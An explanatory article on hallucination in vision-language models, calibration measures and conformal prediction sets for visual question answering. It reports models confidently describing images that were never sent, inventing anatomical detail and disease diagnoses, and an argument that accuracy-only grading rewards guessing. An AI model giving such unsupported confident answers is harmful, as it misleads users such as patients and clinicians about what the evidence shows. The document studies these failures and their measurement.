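# Hallucination in vision-language models and prediction sets for visual question answering

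## Vision-language models, hallucination, calibration and coverage

A vision-language model, often called a "large vision-language model" (LVLM) in research papers, takes an image and some text and produces text in reply. People use these models to interpret photographs, charts, medical scans and road scenes, and the answers are fluent even when the image does not support them. One way to handle the errors is to replace the single answer with a prediction set, a list of candidate answers built to include the right one for at least a chosen share of questions, such as 90%. How useful that 90% figure is depends on how the model arrives at an answer, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and which questions the figure averages over.

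### From an image to a probability

A vision-language model usually combines an image encoder, a connector and a language model. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) still describes this design as the prevalent one. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors that carry information about different regions. The connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then receives the converted vectors and the question as one sequence and continues it with text.

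The connector can be very simple. In LLaVA, an early open model from Liu, Li and colleagues' *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), it was a single trained matrix $W$. Multiplying the encoder's output $Z_v$ by this matrix gives $H_v = W Z_v$, which has the same dimension as a word vector. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more recent open family whose connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of image features into one "visual token". The developers first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, with the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained all three parts together on roughly two trillion more. Qwen3-VL's successor, Qwen3.5, learned from interleaved text, images and video, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), but it too has an encoder that inserts visual tokens into the stream of text.

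The language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, conditional on the image, the question and whatever text it has already produced. The software picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats, until a stop token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $a = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$ to question $q$ about image $v$ is therefore a product:

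$$p(a \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid v, q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

This is the probability that the model continues with these words, and no step in the loop compares the finished sentence with the picture.

### Visual question answering in two forms

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed visual question answering, the task of answering an ordinary-language question about an image. Their dataset had about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. The questions were open-ended, but many of the answers were only a few words long, so the dataset could also be used as a multiple-choice test.

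In the multiple-choice form, the prompt contains the question, the options, a label for each option (A, B, C, D) and an instruction to reply with a label. The answer is typically just one short label, so it is easy to mark. However, accuracy can also depend on formatting details that have nothing to do with vision. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, put the same questions in 48 formats that differed only in the style of labels and punctuation. On one benchmark, changing the format moved the open model LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first among seven models and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points. That was a worst case. On another benchmark, the accuracy of GPT-5.2-nano ranged from 57.2% to 61.4%.

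Answer options also make questions easier. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about streaming video, includes a pilot in which GPT-5.4 answered 200 questions with 55.5% accuracy when given options and 45.0% in free text under strict marking. Half credit for partly right answers raised the free-text score to 55.0%, so much of the gap comes from how such answers are marked. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) also found higher multiple-choice scores for every dataset and method it tested on video questions. Without the video, models kept roughly half of their multiple-choice accuracy, partly by guessing, so a correct choice is weak evidence that a model used the visual input.

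For multiple-choice questions, a prediction set method only has to decide which of the listed answers to keep. For free-text questions, candidate answers must first be generated, and if the right answer is not among them, no threshold can put it into the set.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is an answer or claim that the image does not support. For example, a model hallucinates if it is shown a photograph of a bowl of apples, asked "Which fruit is in the bowl?", and answers "peaches".

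The fruit example comes from *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* by Chen, Min and colleagues (2025). They sort contradictions of the image by scale: a wrong object (peaches for apples), a wrong attribute of a correctly named object (the shape or colour of a clock), and a wrong relation between objects ("to the right of" for "to the left of"). They separate these from errors about the world, such as when a model identifies a picture of the Louvre in Paris as the Egyptian pyramids. The model may have registered the shape well enough but been wrong about which building has it. They call the image errors failures of faithfulness and the world errors failures of factuality. They count both as hallucination, a wider use of the word than the one above.

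The line between factual errors and contradictions of the image is not always sharp. The survey classifies a model's description of lungs with COVID-19 as "healthy" in a chest X-ray as a factuality error, because reading the X-ray takes medical knowledge. But the evidence against "healthy" is in the image, and a radiologist would say that the description contradicts it. The classification depends on how much the viewer needs to know to see the contradiction. An answer key marks "peaches" and "Egyptian pyramids" wrong in the same way, so a method that learns only from right and wrong answers doesn't learn to distinguish the two kinds of error.

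### Three places to read a confidence

Suppose the fruit question comes with four options, and the model gives the letter for peaches a probability of 0.62, apples 0.30, pears 0.06 and plums 0.02. The 0.62 is a confidence read from token probabilities. Reading it requires no extra computation, but the user needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. Confidence is harder to interpret in free text, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one, and the probability of a single answer is split between wordings such as "peaches" and "some peaches".

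A second source of confidence is agreement among repeated answers. Here one asks the question many times, with random sampling switched on, and counts. Ye and Wei (2025), in *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models*, drew 36 responses per question, grouped those with the same meaning and used each group's share as its probability. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, reworded yes-or-no questions instead of resampling, and took the share of the $n$ answers $\hat a_i$ that match the majority answer $\bar a$:

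$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat a_i = \bar a\}.$$

If eight of ten rewordings of "Is there a peach?" get a yes, $C$ is 0.8. Where token probabilities are available, the second version weights each matching answer by its probability, so eight yeses at 0.7 each give 0.56. Counting works on any model that returns text, but it requires running the model many times. A model that misreads the bowl the same way every time also gets a $C$ of 1 despite being wrong.

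The third source is the model's own statement, where the prompt asks for a confidence along with the answer and the model writes, for example, "9 out of 10". This takes little computation and is easy to understand, but the 9 is another generated token, and nothing in the mechanism ties it to the token probabilities or to the count. A confident hallucination is an answer that the image does not support but that comes with a high confidence, either from token probabilities or stated in words.

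### When a stated 80% means 80%

Confidence calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. Among all the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 80%, about 80% are right. The standard measure of departure from this is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

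$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here is an invented case with 100 answers, all of which fall into three bins.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09. Real models have often done much worse. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the ECE of models' stated confidence, using ten bins, on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects. It was 0.047 for OpenAI's o3, 0.321 for GPT-4.1 and 0.496 for the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The Qwen model was right 38.7% of the time, so if it was overconfident in every bin, its average stated confidence was about 88%. These models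 date from early 2025. Even o3, the best of them, had an ECE of 0.242 on the mathematical benchmark MathVista.

However, a low ECE does not show that a model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. In the table, the model gets 72 of 100 answers right. If every stated confidence were replaced by 0.72, all the answers would fall into one bin with an accuracy of 0.72, and the ECE would drop from 0.09 to zero. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would no longer help identify the 28 wrong answers.

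A constant confidence of 0.72 cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means the score separates right from wrong completely. The AUROC is 0.62 for the confidences in the table and exactly 0.5 for the constant.

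A real model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its confidence barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) tested the stated confidence of Qwen3-VL-4B on CLEVR, a benchmark of visual reasoning questions. Accuracy was 92.0% and ECE was only 0.025, but AUROC was 0.517, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. After they trained the model to report separate confidences for what it saw and how it reasoned, ECE on CLEVR got slightly worse (0.035) and AUROC rose to 0.797. Choosing between the two models by ECE alone would mean picking the original, whose confidence was nearly useless for finding errors.

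Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, suspect that calibration training rewards a model for learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty and reporting that figure, regardless of how it reached the particular answer. When they blocked models from attending to their own written reasoning before reporting a confidence, confidence fell a little as more of the reasoning was blocked, then rose when all of it was. In one case the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B corrected itself repeatedly, arrived at a wrong answer and reported a confidence of 9 out of 10. Still, within single benchmarks, the model that Xiao and colleagues trained ranks right answers over wrong ones much more often than chance, so its confidence does carry information about individual questions. The experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that little of this information comes from the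 reasoning that the user can read.

### Prediction sets and what 90% refers to

A prediction set is built from a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits the question and the image. Ye and Wei use one minus the candidate's probability, so in the fruit example peaches score 0.38, apples 0.70, pears 0.94 and plums 0.98. The set keeps every candidate whose score does not exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the set is {peaches, apples}, which includes the correct answer, apples, even though the model's most probable answer, peaches, is a hallucination.

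The threshold comes from a calibration set, a few hundred or a few thousand questions with known answers that the developer has held out for the purpose. Roughly, it is the value that the scores of 90% of the right answers in that set stay at or below. The user picks the rate of misses to allow, the risk level $\alpha$ (here 0.1), and the guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

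This probability is called marginal coverage because it averages over the questions that might come in and the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The guarantee needs one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions and the new question together would not change their joint distribution. In effect, any of these questions is as likely as any other to be the new one. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption, but it generally fails if the calibration photographs are sharp and the new one comes from a dirty camera at night.

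Ye and Wei use "calibration" in two senses. Confidence calibration concerns whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Calibrating a prediction set means choosing its threshold with held-out labelled questions. Neither requires the other. If a model is badly overconfident and right answers often get a probability of 0.05, the threshold moves up towards 0.95 and the sets grow until enough of them contain the right answer. The coverage guarantee still holds when the score is poor, but the user gets longer lists of answers.

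Prediction sets do not remove confident hallucinations. Change the fruit example so that peaches get 0.97 and apples 0.02, and leave the threshold at 0.75. The set is now {peaches}, a single wrong answer that looks certain, and the guarantee allows for it as one of the 10% of misses. The 90% guarantee also does not apply separately to sets that look certain. Suppose that 1,000 questions produce 100 misses, that 600 of the sets contain just one answer, and that all the misses are among those 600. Coverage is still 90%, but a user who trusts single answers is wrong one time in six. The user also sees only one set for one picture, which raises the question of what they can infer from the 90%.

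## Experiments on why models answer confidently without visual support

To find out why a model might give "peaches" a probability of 0.97 when the image shows a bowl of apples, researchers have removed the image, blurred part of it, asked about objects it doesn't show, and measured what happens inside the model as it answers. Others have argued on theoretical grounds that the usual way of grading models rewards confident guesses.

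### Removing the image

The simplest test is to ask about a picture without sending one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays and skin lesions to circuit diagrams and license plates. It tested commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A mirage, as the paper defines it, occurs when a model describes an absent image without expressing any doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting anatomical detail. In response to a question about a license plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas plate number.

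GPT-5 also graded the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed any sign of uncertainty. A one-word answer of "Spanish" to a question about a newspaper's language counts the same as a paragraph of invented headlines. The 60% therefore mostly measures how often models fail to flag that the image is missing.

Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models detected the missing image more often in their consumer apps than through their APIs, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". A system that continues text with probable text would be expected to describe a missing image, because a question about an X-ray is normally followed by a description of one. Asadi and colleagues suspect that training does little to discourage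 this, because it rewards a correct answer whether the model got it from the image or the text.

In medicine, the invented findings tend towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a non-existent chest X-ray, brain scan, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times for each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may make the model more likely to name a disease, but a failed upload could produce much the same prompt.

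In the second part of the study, the researchers ran four models with and without images on six benchmarks that had known answers. They then divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. Each model's ratio averaged 70% to 80% across the benchmarks. On single benchmarks the ratio ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

These ratios overstate how much the models got from the text, because they include lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so if a model scored 70% with the images, guessing without them would give a ratio of 71%. The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks also told the models that they "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model that followed instructions could not decline to answer. But guessing doesn't explain all of the correct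 answers. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 877 of 2,000 questions (44%) right without images, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

When the image was missing, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested if the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model which behaves as if an image were present draws on patterns that it does not use when told to guess. That may be right, but the warning also asked the model to write out its reason for the answer, so the two prompts differed in more than one way. Benchmark designers often look for questions that need no image by asking a model to guess, and whatever the explanation, this method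 misses some of them.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it ranked above every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is stronger evidence about ReXVQA than about the commercial models, because the small model was trained on the benchmark's own questions and could learn how its right and wrong options are written. Still, the result shows that a high score on ReXVQA does not prove that a system can interpret X-rays.

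Their remedy is a filter called B-Clean. It runs every model without images, removes each question that any model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With three models, it removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Left after B-Clean | GPT-5.1 accuracy, before and after | Gemini-3-Pro, before and after | Gemini-2.5-Pro, before and after |
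| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 81.0%, 72.8% | 68.0%, 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% | 65.9%, 39.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 68.8%, 23.2% | 63.5%, 22.1% |

Some of the three quarters of questions that B-Clean removed may still need the image, because models can guess correctly without it. Three models guessing at random and independently among five options would get at least one hit on $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those. The filter also removes questions whose wording helps a model and keeps those whose wording misleads it, which probably explains how GPT-5.1 could score 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from chance. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores only serve to compare the models used in the filtering.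 On MMMU-Pro, all three models still got about 70% right on questions that none of them had answered correctly without the images, so they do use images a good deal.

### Hiding the part that matters

With no image at all, a model is in an unusual situation. A gentler test leaves the image in place and hides only what the question is about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, did this with six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, among them LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. For a question such as "Is there a spoon in the image?", software picks out the noun, an object detector draws a box around the best match, a second program trims the box to the object's outline, and a strong blur covers that area. Zhang then compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the clear image, $p$, and with the blurred one, $p'$:

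$$\text{VSI} = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}.$$

This Visual Sensitivity Index is zero if the blur changes nothing. Zhang calls a model insensitive on a question if the index is below 0.05. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10, and blurring the image lowers "yes" to 0.80, the index is about 0.04 and the model counts as insensitive. If blurring lowers "yes" to 0.75 instead, the index is 0.07, which is above the threshold.

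By this measure, the models were insensitive on 40% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and on which of three perception benchmarks Zhang used. Blurring the whole image had a much larger effect. In a sample of 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the local blur on 41.5% and to the full blur on only 6%. So the models respond to images, but often not to the part the question is about. Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions (the average rank correlation was 0.40), so the questions and images themselves must be part of the cause.

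Some of this insensitivity is harmless. Half of the questions in POPE, one of the three benchmarks, ask about objects that are not in the picture. If there is no spoon, there is nothing relevant to blur, and a model that keeps answering "no" is right. Zhang's procedure blurs the whole image when the detector finds no match, but this happened on fewer than 3% of POPE questions. If the sample had POPE's usual even split, the detector must have boxed something else for nearly all of the absent objects, and blurring the wrong thing should not change the answer. When the object is present, it can remain recognisable through a blur, or the model may infer it from the rest of the scene.

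The error rates call for caution, because a model can answer correctly while ignoring an image region and incorrectly while responding to it. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the least sensitive fifth of answers had an error rate of 10.5%, and the most sensitive fifth had no errors. On MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual details, the least sensitive fifth had a lower error rate (15.0%) than the most sensitive fifth (25.0%).

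The most worrying cases are 11 questions Zhang found on which three models from two families all gave wrong answers with high confidence, and these answers were among each model's least sensitive. In the six cases Zhang prints, each model gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Some of these answers deny plainly visible objects. A prediction set based on one minus the probability would need a threshold above 0.99 to include the right answer to such a question, and a threshold that high would exclude almost no answers.

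Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, also used blur, increasing it in steps on twelve benchmarks. A substantial share of answers stayed the same through every step and still earned credit. However, a weakness of blurring is that it removes evidence without changing the correct answer. If a model answers "yes, there is a car" and someone blurs the car, "yes" is still the right answer about the original scene.

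Editing the picture so that the right answer changes avoids this problem. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) did this with classic optical illusions. For example, if a drawing shows two equal lines that look unequal, an editor could lengthen one so that they really are unequal. A model that compares the lines should change its answer, whereas one that recognises the drawing and repeats the textbook explanation will not. The paper found that many models kept their answer when the visual evidence changed. Its likely reasons include the influence of familiar text, low image resolution, and visual features that the encoder does not separate well. An unchanged answer shows that the model failed to use the edit, but not which of these caused the failure. Famous illusions are also an extreme case, because so much text about them repeats one answer.

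### Asking about objects that are not there

If familiar text fills in for the picture, models should make more mistakes when a wrong answer is plausible. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests this by changing the question and leaving the picture alone. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset with labels for 80 types of object, and asked questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" For each photograph, three questions name objects that are present and three name objects that are absent. The absent objects come from one of three sources:

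- random: any object that is not in the photograph;
- popular: the objects that appear most often in the dataset as a whole, apart from those in the photograph;
- adversarial: the objects that most often appear together with those in the photograph, but are missing from it.

For a photograph of a dining table without chairs, a random question might ask about a giraffe and an adversarial one about a chair. A model that relies on which objects usually appear with tables should do worse on the chair question.

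InstructBLIP was the best of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023, but its accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random questions to 81.4% on the popular ones and 74.4% on the adversarial ones. Three others, including the first LLaVA, answered "yes" to at least 95% of questions and so scored little better than 50%. Their main fault was a general tendency to answer "yes", whether or not the object in the question is commonly found with those in the image.

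The captions that Li and colleagues also collected provide more direct evidence for co-occurrence. Depending on the model, 56% to 66% of the objects invented in images with a dining table belonged to the ten types that most often accompany dining tables in COCO. Across all images, the ten most common types overall made up 42% to 55% of invented objects. If all 80 types in the dataset were equally likely, any ten would account for about an eighth. This is a strong association, but Li and colleagues did not alter any training data to see if the inventions changed. Visual resemblance may also contribute, since a chair that tends to appear near tables may look like other things that appear there.

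Later results show a much smaller effect. Liu and colleagues measured baselines for their method of rewording yes-or-no questions. On the three kinds of question, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.5%, 81.7% and 79.6%, and CogVLM2 scored 88.5%, 85.9% and 84.8%. The gap between random and adversarial questions was 14 points for InstructBLIP but under 4 for CogVLM2. All three are older open models. In Zhang's sample, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 88% of POPE questions correctly, excluding the 28% on which it produced unusable repetitive text.

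At this level, errors in the answer key start to matter. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the photographs and found wrong labels in the COCO annotations, spread unevenly over the three kinds of question. Correcting them changed the ranking of models. The effect was large in *SpecLook* (2026), which tests a method for deciding where in an image a model should look. Of 234 early answers marked wrong under the original POPE labels, 137 were right under the corrected labels, and another 41 belonged to questions that RePOPE dropped as ambiguous. That left 56 errors, about a quarter of the original count.

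The corrections also affect the co-occurrence finding. RePOPE kept 2,774 of 3,000 random questions but only 2,684 of 3,000 adversarial ones, so ambiguous questions are more common where the absent object is plausible. This makes sense because a small chair that annotators miss is likely to be beside a table. Some of the extra "hallucinations" on adversarial questions were therefore probably correct answers. This cannot explain a 14-point gap like InstructBLIP's, but it could explain a good part of a 4-point gap.

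### Looking for the lost information inside the model

A model may answer wrongly about a visible object because the encoder failed to record the relevant detail, or because the detail reached the language model but did not affect the answer. A confidence score computed from the later stages could in principle use the unused detail to improve, but it cannot recover detail the encoder lost.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tests the same visual ability at the encoder's output, after the connector and in the final answer, so a drop in performance between two points shows where the ability is lost. The usual tool for testing inside the model is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds on new images, those numbers contain the fact in a form that is easy to extract.

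The argument that the encoder loses visual information goes back to Tong and colleagues (2024), who, as Zhang recounts, traced failures of multimodal models to blind spots in CLIP. CLIP is an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and both LLaVA models in Zhang's study use it. If an encoder gives two visibly different pictures nearly the same vectors, a language model has little information to distinguish them. However, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) cites evidence that some of CLIP's apparent limits come from how researchers test it. A standard test compresses the whole image into a single vector and compares it with the output of a weak text encoder. A vision-language model instead receives many vectors for different parts of the image, and these can hold details that the single vector lacks.

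Other studies find visual information at later points in the model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports cases in which the model already contains the visual information needed for a perception task. Zhang makes the strongest claim of this kind, that the encoder captures the local blur but the language model fails to pass this information on. On 83 images where the blur barely changed the output of Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on each model's own encoder could tell blurred from clear images with 72% to 79% accuracy, yet the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of these images.

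The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The probe learned to detect blur, and a model asked about a spoon has no reason to change its answer just because something is blurry. To show that the encoder held the relevant evidence, the probe would have to predict whether there is a spoon. Zhang also picked the 83 images because Qwen3-VL-8B's output hardly changed on them, so that model would be expected to change few answers. On a comparison set of sensitive images, the probes reached 86% to 91%, so the blur was harder to detect on the insensitive images and may have removed less from them.

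Zhou and colleagues come closer to the right measurement. In three models, they tracked information about the correct answer through the layers of the language model. They could read this information out in the middle layers, but it had little effect on the output until the last layers. They confirmed this by swapping internal states between runs, which shifted the answer only when the states came from late layers. A probe's success at a given layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer influences the answer. The results do not yet show that the model ignores the evidence, because a network that collects evidence early and settles on an answer late would produce the same pattern when it answers correctly.

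It is also unclear where in the image to look for the evidence. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) used causal tracing, which disturbs a model's input and tests which internal states affect the answer. The visual tokens with the most influence often lay outside the object the question was about. An encoder mixes information from different regions, so a token for the tablecloth can carry information about the spoon. The model may instead be inferring the spoon from its surroundings. Either way, a probe or blur confined to the spoon would miss some of the information that affects the answer.

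The evidence suggests that both explanations apply, in a mixture that varies with the question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found signs of a similar mixture among mirages. In two open models, linear probes on internal activity recorded with the image present identified mirage-related answers better than a text-only classifier did. Differences between benchmarks fit two patterns. In one, the model's internal state resembles its state for an image that contains the unsupported content. In the other, the answer follows from the text and the visual part plays little role. Removing misleading patterns from the training text might help in the second case but probably not in the first.

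### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

None of this explains why a model with weak visual evidence answers instead of saying that it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade models. They also prove a theorem about errors in calibrated models, but their argument about grading is simpler and does not depend on it.

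Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random pick among four fruits earns 0.25 points on average, so a model tuned to score well on such tests should never abstain. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Most of the ten benchmarks test text or code, but the common visual benchmarks also report plain accuracy.

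Their proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

| Chance that the answer is right | Score for answering, no penalty | Target 0.5 (penalty 1) | Target 0.75 (penalty 3) |
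| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Abstaining scores 0 in every column. A model with 60% confidence in the answer "peaches" should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers might also explain why a model gives its guess a probability as high as 0.97. Suppose the evidence supports peaches at 0.40, apples at 0.35, pears at 0.15 and plums at 0.10. A model that samples its answer from these probabilities scores $0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.315$ points on average, while one that always answers "peaches" scores 0.40. Training therefore pushes the probability of peaches towards 1, although the evidence for peaches has not improved. Ordinary training on text does not have this effect, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities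 match the actual frequencies.

There is some evidence that this happens. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is one text-based test of one model from 2023, and it does not separate the effect of the grading rule from the other changes in that phase of training. The argument also explains only part of the behaviour in the image-free experiments. A rule that never rewards abstaining explains why a model names a tissue when there is no slide, but not why it adds invented anatomical detail when a single word would earn the same point.

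### What each design can show about cause

Suppose a model shown a photograph of a bowl of apples answers "peaches" with a probability of 0.97. If it also answers "peaches" without the photograph, the wording of the question is enough to produce that answer, but the model may still have mistaken yellowish apples for peaches the first time. If the answer stays the same when the fruit is blurred, the model did not need the fine detail, but it may still have relied on colour, which survives a blur. Swapping the apples for plums and then for pears is more informative, because if the answer is still "peaches" each time, it does not depend on which of these fruits is in the bowl.

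A test like POPE compares error rates over many questions, so it cannot explain any individual answer. It can show that models make more errors about plausible objects than implausible ones. To show that the training data are responsible, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on data that differ only in how often, for example, peaches appear in bowls.

If "apples" can be recovered from the encoder's output with a probe, the information was there, though perhaps in a form that the language model cannot use. Replacing an internal state with one from another run can show whether that state affects the answer, but it only locates the fault within the finished model. Testing whether grading causes the overconfidence would require training two copies from the same starting point, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and comparing their confidence on images that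 do not support an answer.

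## The proof behind prediction sets, with a worked example

The coverage guarantee for prediction sets holds whether a model's errors come from its image encoder, its training text or the way developers grade it, because the proof uses only the order of the nonconformity scores and requires no assumptions about the model.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces conformal prediction, the theory behind these sets, to work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues between 1996 and 1999. The general form retrains the model for each candidate answer to each new question, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and others introduced split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version, which leaves the trained model unchanged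 and needs only a calibration set.

### The algorithm

The developer first fixes a score $s(x, y)$, where $x$ is an image with its question and $y$ is a candidate answer. The rest takes three steps:

1. For each of the $n$ calibration questions, compute the score of the right answer, $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$.
2. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
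3. For a new question, score every option and keep those at or below $\hat q$.

The scores of wrong options on the calibration questions play no role.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th score, so by convention the threshold is infinite and the set contains every option. This happens whenever $n + 1 < 1/\alpha$, so a developer needs at least 9 calibration questions for a risk level of 0.1 and at least 99 for 0.01. With eight questions, using the largest score as the threshold would give just 8/9, or 89%, coverage.

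### Why the sets reach the promised coverage

Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the right answer to the new question. We don't know which option is right, but the prediction set contains it exactly when $S_{n+1} \leq \hat q$.

Suppose first that no two scores are equal, and put all $n+1$ scores in order, including the new one. Exchangeability means that the new score is equally likely to be in any of the $n+1$ positions. If it is in position $k$ or lower, at most $k-1$ calibration scores are below it, so it does not exceed the $k$-th smallest of them. If it is in a higher position, at least $k$ calibration scores are below it, so it exceeds the threshold. The set therefore contains the right answer for $k$ of the $n+1$ positions:

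$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \geq 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so coverage is also below $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. With 999 calibration questions, coverage exceeds the target by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The lower bound still holds when scores tie, because one can break ties at random and use the same argument, and keeping every option at the threshold can only enlarge the prediction set. But ties can push coverage well above the target, so *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) adds to the upper bound the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. This term matters when probabilities come from counting sampled answers, because 36 responses allow at most 37 different frequencies. Ye and Wei use such counts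 but give the upper bound without this term.

Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ in the formula matters in small samples. With ten calibration questions and a risk level of 0.2, using $n$ gives the eighth smallest score, which covers 80% of the calibration questions but only 8/11, or 73%, of new ones. Using $n+1$ gives the ninth smallest, which covers 82% of new ones.

The argument also requires the developer to fix the score without using the calibration questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the developer picks whichever of two models has the lower error on those questions. The same problem would arise if the developer tried twenty prompts and kept the one with the smallest sets on the calibration data. The developer needs a separate batch of labelled questions for such choices.

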